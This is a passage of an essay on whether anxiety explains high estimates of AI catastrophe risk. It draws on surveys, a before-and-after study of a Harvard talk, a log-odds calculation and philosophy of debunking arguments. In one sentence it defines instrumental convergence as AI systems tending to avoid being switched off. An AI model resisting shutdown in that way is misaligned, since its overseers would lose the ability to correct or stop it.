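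In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a similar disagreement using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, rather than bringing the opponents together. They used several language models to extract the speakers' reasoning, and human coders checked a sample. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and cause and effect, and seldom over current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about the present state of the technology, but disagreed about how fast AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

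Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. Chronic worriers also produce longer chains of thought, but the difference here is small. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt obliged to argue their case more fully, and they make no claim about why the speakers hold their views. The podcast study shows where the speakers disagree but can't rule out temperament as the source, since an anxious person and a calm one could well disagree about whether people would recover from a failure.

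### Familiarity with the arguments

Critics of high estimates look for a psychological explanation of concern about AI, but some researchers have tried to explain why other experts are unconcerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI (a correlation of −0.23).

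That is about 5% of shared variation, almost exactly what Wake and colleagues found for fear and the response to risk. A critic who dismisses high estimates as anxiety on the basis of 5% would also have to dismiss low ones as ignorance, and 5% is too little to justify either.

The direction of influence is also unclear. People who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it, so concern may lead to familiarity. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship program in which Field did the study. They knew the concepts and strongly disagreed that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. A few such people can produce much of a correlation of this size. Only about one in ten of the experts Field emailed replied, and those with strong views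 may have been the most willing to respond. He did not measure personality or probability estimates.

Field also gave each expert a short passage to read. Some read a warning about AI by a leading researcher or a vivid account of the near future, while others read an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had any effect. If unfamiliarity keeps concern low, a few minutes of reading doesn't seem to be enough to change that.

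### Changes within the same people

Differences between people's estimates could always be due to differences in temperament. But neuroticism barely changes in an hour, so it can't by itself explain why someone says 50% at six o'clock and 70% at seven.

Kestin and Soares (2026) measured changes of this kind in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

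The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, taking the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of people gave the same answer as before. How much people moved depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
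| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if arguments affect estimates, because newcomers had the most to learn. But newcomers may also have been the most easily swayed by a persuasive speaker, and people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel they ought to give a higher number. The answers were anonymous, which should have reduced that pressure. The fall among the experts comes from just two people.

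The Harvard figures are weak evidence of what most people believe. The audience chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them put the risk at around 50% or more before Soares spoke. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded, the median answer was 5%. Self-selection is less of a problem for the change in estimates, because Kestin and Soares compared each person's answer with that person's answer an hour earlier, although a less interested audience might have responded differently. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

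Before the Harvard event, people who knew more about the arguments gave similar estimates to the others, and afterwards they gave lower ones. The event therefore did not reproduce the link Field found between familiarity and concern, perhaps because few people who found the idea absurd would have come.

Temperament could still have influenced whose estimates changed. A talk about extinction may have made people anxious, and an anxious disposition could have made some of them react more strongly, but Kestin and Soares measured neither mood nor personality. The change also doesn't explain why the attendees differed so much before the talk, when 57% of them put the risk at 40% or higher and 43% put it lower. After an hour of argument, the split had shifted only to 65% and 35%.

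## Whether an anxious temperament shows that an estimate is too high

Nobody seems to have compared people's trait anxiety with their estimates of AI catastrophe risk, so anyone who explains high estimates by anxiety has to rely on results about other questions. The table compares some of those questions with the one about AI.

| People and question | Whom the event would strike | Form of the answer | Check on accuracy |
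|---|---|---|---|
| Students facing an examination: mishaps | Oneself or another person | Nine-point scale | None |
| Students in Istanbul: everyday misfortunes | Oneself | Phrases | None |
| People afraid of flying: air disasters | Oneself | Percentages | None |
| PTSD patients: famines and other world events | Mostly strangers | Numbers from 0 to 100 | None |
| Patients with generalized anxiety: their own worries | Oneself | Numbers | Outcomes over 30 days |
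| Healthy adults: electric shocks | Oneself | Percentages | Outcome of every trial |
| Members of the public: AI destroying humankind | Everyone | Agreement with a statement | None |
| AI catastrophe estimate | Everyone | Percentage | Impossible in advance |

None of the other rows matches the last one. The surveys about AI destroying humankind recorded agreement, not probability. The two studies that checked accuracy dealt with small personal events, and anxious people did badly in one and well in the other. The question about world events is closest in form, because people gave numbers for events that would mostly affect strangers. Anxious patients' answers to it were not significantly higher than other people's, but it covered events such as famines, which are common, while human extinction has never happened.

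### How far anxiety could move an estimate

We can still work out roughly how much anxiety would change AI catastrophe estimates if it affected them about as strongly as it affects other responses to risk. Percentage points are an awkward measure of this change, because going from 50% to 55% is a small change of mind, while going from 0.1% to 5.1% means treating a danger as about fifty times more likely.

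Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, avoid the problem. A 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0, while a 5% chance has odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of about −2.9. Adding one unit to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting estimate.

Suppose the median estimate is 5% and estimates, in log-odds, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of people give figures between 0.7% and 28%. The median matches the 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 people answered that survey's question and their average was 16.2%, well above the median because some gave very high figures. The standard deviation is a guess. A value of 2 gives an average of about 13%, and 2.4 would give the survey's 16%, so 2 may be slightly too low.

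For the correlation between anxiety and estimates, we can try 0.22, the average that Wake and colleagues found between fear and the response to risk, and 0.34, which the German survey found between anxiety symptoms and worry about AI. Someone's predicted log-odds are −2.9 plus the product of the correlation, 2, and the number of standard deviations by which their anxiety exceeds the average. About one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average. At two standard deviations, the lower correlation adds 0.88 to the log-odds, which raises the predicted estimate from 5% to 11%.

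| | Correlation of 0.22 | Correlation of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted estimate, anxiety two standard deviations above average | 11% | 17% |
| Predicted estimate, anxiety two standard deviations below average | 2% | 1% |
| Standard deviations of extra anxiety needed to reach 50% | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Average anxiety of people who say 50% | 0.3 above the mean | 0.5 above the mean |

Anxiety alone would almost never raise anyone's estimate from 5% to 50%. If anxiety follows a bell curve, about one person in a hundred thousand is at least 4.3 standard deviations above average. Only about one in a hundred billion would be at least 6.7 above, and far fewer people than that are alive.

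The bottom row shows the anxiety predicted from a person's estimate. An estimate of 50% is about 1.5 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.22, the predicted anxiety is only about 0.33 standard deviations above average, so something other than anxiety must account for most of what makes the estimate unusual. A critic who infers from a 50% estimate that someone is very anxious will usually be wrong.

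Anxiety would still make high estimates more common. With the lower correlation, about one in seven people two standard deviations above average in anxiety would give an estimate of 50% or more, compared with one in fifteen people of average anxiety. But the critics' claim that high estimates reflect temperament more than evidence would require a much larger correlation. Anxiety would account for half the variation only if the correlation were about 0.71, and the predicted estimate for the very anxious would then be 47%.

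These figures are based on the assumption that the correlation arises because anxiety raises people's estimates, but expecting a catastrophe can also make people anxious. The correlations also come from research on gambles, everyday risks and worry, and may not hold for AI. The guess about the spread matters less, since a spread of 2.4 would change the predictions for very anxious people from 11% and 17% to 13% and 21%.

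### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if anxiety raises people's estimates, it doesn't follow that a particular anxious person's estimate is wrong. The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves, and the daydream isn't evidence either way.

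C. S. Lewis named one form of this mistake "Bulverism" in an essay from the 1940s. He imagined a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody again, since he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain how they came to be wrong. Lewis objected that people must show that a belief is mistaken before they explain the mistake. If a man says he has plenty of money in the bank, somebody has to check his accounts to find out whether he does, because studying his hopes won't reveal it.

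An essay that attributes fear of AI to a need for control, without first showing that the danger is small, makes Bulver's mistake. But Lewis's advice to show that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it is hard to follow when nobody can check the belief directly, as with AI risk. In such cases, how someone reached a judgment may be good evidence about whether to trust it. For example, spectators who couldn't see a foul are right to question the penalty if the referee is the striker's father.

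### When an influence is a reason for doubt

Some explanations of a belief also support it. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. If anxiety leads someone to read hundreds of papers on AI safety, the anxiety helps cause their estimate, but what they read may still justify it.

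Other causes of a belief have nothing to do with whether it is true. Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

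Vavova doesn't think Cohen can ignore where he studied. He might reply that his reasons are either good or bad, and that if they are good, he was lucky to go somewhere that taught them. She argues that this reply would also excuse someone who learned that a hypnotist had made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. But she doesn't think that every irrelevant influence discredits a belief. Upbringing and circumstance influence nearly everything people think, so a rule that discredited every belief with such an influence would leave them with almost none.

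Vavova imagines an experiment to separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. People watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data convincing and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell her that the video contained subliminal cues for half the participants, and that everyone who was shown the cues found the data convincing. She can't reason that pets obviously do help and that she must therefore have been in the other half. For all she knows, there is a 50% chance that the cues led her to misread the data. Someone could conceivably have primed the experimenters too, but they have no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

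Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason doesn't depend on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it. How far they should revise the belief, and in which direction, depends on how their judgment has been distorted. Someone who learns only that their judgment is distorted may not know which way to correct it.

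In the dispute over AI, a critic therefore can't show that anxiety has distorted an estimate by pointing out that it is far above the true risk, because the true risk is what the two sides disagree about. Someone with a high estimate also can't reply that anxiety must have helped them notice a danger that calmer people miss. Both need other evidence, such as how well anxious people judge questions with known answers. That evidence gives an anxious person some reason to distrust predictions about their own daily life, but it is much less informative about predictions of events that would affect everyone.

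An anxious person who wanted to correct for their temperament could use the calculation above. If average anxiety is the neutral point, someone two standard deviations above it would subtract 0.88 from their log-odds, or 1.36 with the higher correlation. An estimate of 50% would fall to 29% or 20%. Making this large correction requires knowing how anxious the person is. A critic who knows only that someone said 50% can infer just 0.3 or 0.5 standard deviations of extra anxiety, so the same method would lower the estimate only to 46% or 42%.

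White offers a reason to think that anxiety adds nothing to the argument. As Vavova describes his view, discoveries like Cohen's are disturbing only because they reveal disagreement among able people. If so, a person with a high estimate should worry that many informed people give low ones, not that they themselves are anxious. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs.

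Some philosophers also think that the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion. An anxious person and a calm one might then reach 20% and 2% without either being irrational, perhaps because they weigh the evidence by different standards. Vavova points out that people can still fall short of their own standards, such as by holding contradictory beliefs. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and gives the whole sequence 75% has made a mistake under any standards.

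### Taking someone's word and checking an argument

Temperament matters more when people rely on someone's judgment than when they can examine the reasons for themselves. Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what we believe comes from the word of others. Suppose a researcher says that after ten years in the field she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. A listener who can't follow the research has to decide how far to trust her. Her knowledge, her track record and who pays her all bear on that, and so does her temperament if it tends to push her estimates up. If a colleague has predicted redundancies every spring for ten years and there have never been any, the eleventh prediction is little reason to worry.

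But suppose this year the colleague brings figures. The company spends $3 million a month, earns $2 million and has $4 million in the bank, so at this rate it will run out of money in four months. The colleague's anxiety has no bearing on this arithmetic. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute one of the figures or find something the colleague left out, such as a customer who is about to pay a large bill.

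Much of the case for AI risk consists of arguments that people can check in this way. The argument from instrumental convergence, for example, is right or wrong regardless of how anxious its supporters are, and a critic who thinks it is wrong can say which step fails.

An AI catastrophe estimate usually combines argument and personal judgment. Anyone can check the multiplication of probabilities in a chain of steps, but each probability is somebody's judgment, and a listener who can't assess it has to take that person's word. Temperament can also affect which reasons an argument includes. A worrier who easily thinks of reasons to expect a disaster may make only true statements but leave out the reasons against it. Checking each statement won't reveal the omission, though asking someone who disagrees might.

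Surveys combine the judgments of many people, so temperament hardly affects the result unless the group as a whole is unusual. Suppose AI researchers were, on average, half a standard deviation more anxious than the public. By the calculation above, correcting for this would lower their median estimate from 5% to about 4% with either of the two correlations.

### The same test for calm people

Any argument for lowering an unusually anxious person's estimate is also an argument for raising the estimate of someone with unusually low anxiety. By the same method, someone whose anxiety is two standard deviations below average should raise a 1% estimate of the risk to about 2% or 4%. The 2023 forum post applied its guess about personality in both directions, while the essay on paranoia diagnosed only people who are afraid.

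The correction also assumes that average anxiety is the neutral point. People in good spirits can be too optimistic, so estimates might be most accurate at a somewhat higher level of anxiety. If that level were one standard deviation above average, a very anxious person's estimate of 50% would fall only to 39% with the lower correlation, and an estimate of 5% from a person of average anxiety would rise to about 8%.

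Testing both sides can favor one of them rather than a point halfway between. In one of Vavova's versions of the Oxford story, Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction is highly charismatic and its leading defender at Oxford is a bore. Harvard students are then more likely to adopt their teacher's opinion uncritically, and Cohen can reasonably keep his belief, because the teachers' charisma doesn't depend on whether the distinction is sound. A critic of high AI catastrophe estimates needs a similar difference between anxious and calm forecasters. It would be enough to show that, on public questions unrelated to AI, anxious forecasters make larger errors than calm ones and that those errors are overestimates.

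Without such evidence, each side can keep attributing the other's view to psychology. Lewis remarked that everyone can play Bulver's game all day long. The critic says that the worried researcher is anxious, and the researcher replies that the critic finds this explanation comforting. Both may be right without having said anything about AI.

### Frequent false alarms and the chance of a fire

People sometimes defend anxious judgments by saying that it is better to be safe than sorry. Randolph Nesse (2018) makes that idea precise in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why panic, pain and vomiting so often occur when nothing is seriously wrong. A good smoke detector gives many false alarms, because an alarm over burnt toast is a nuisance but a missed fire can kill people.

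Nesse's example is a noise that might have come from a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100 divided by 10,000, or 1%. Someone who hears a hundred noises that each carry a 1% chance, and runs from all of them, will on average run from nothing 99 times. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his calculations, which showed that false alarms should vastly outnumber responses to real danger when defenses use few resources.

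He had stated a more general rule in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), that a defense is worthwhile whenever the harm it does is smaller than the expected harm it prevents. If running only halved the damage from an attack, it would save 5,000 calories instead of 10,000, and running would be justified only if the chance of a lion were above 2%.

Someone who runs when the chance of a lion is 1% can accept that there is probably no lion. They run because an attack could kill them. In the same way, a person may want strict controls on AI while putting the chance of catastrophe at 2%, so a critic can't infer from their support for controls that they think catastrophe is likely.

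People with high estimates can make a related mistake. Someone who believes the chance is 1% may say 10% to be safe, because the outcome would be so terrible. If a government then multiplies the 10% by the cost of a catastrophe, it counts the terrible outcome twice and may spend up to ten times as much on protection as the risk warrants. The smoke detector principle can justify precautions against an unlikely catastrophe without justifying a higher estimate of its probability.

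Evolution may have made this mistake natural. Johnson (2013) describes a related principle called error management. When people can't predict the odds precisely and one kind of error does more harm than the other, a bias towards the less harmful error can be an effective strategy. Such a bias could work by making dangers feel more likely than they are. If anxious people have more of it, critics would have an independent reason to expect anxious people's estimates to be too high. But calm people presumably have some of this bias too, and someone who writes down the probability and the harm separately has less need of a biased feeling to make them careful.

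The principle recommends frequent alarms only when responding is a small burden, and strict controls on AI might be a large one. If the controls did a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe and would completely prevent it, they would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe without them were above 10%. Nesse notes that better information allows fewer false alarms without loss of safety. For AI, that information could come from research that helps distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones.

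Nesse also argues that blocking unnecessary alarms can relieve a great deal of suffering, as long as people can tell when an alarm is essential. A person who has already decided what to do about AI may gain little from also lying awake over it. Treatment could ease their anxiety without changing their estimate or the precautions they support.
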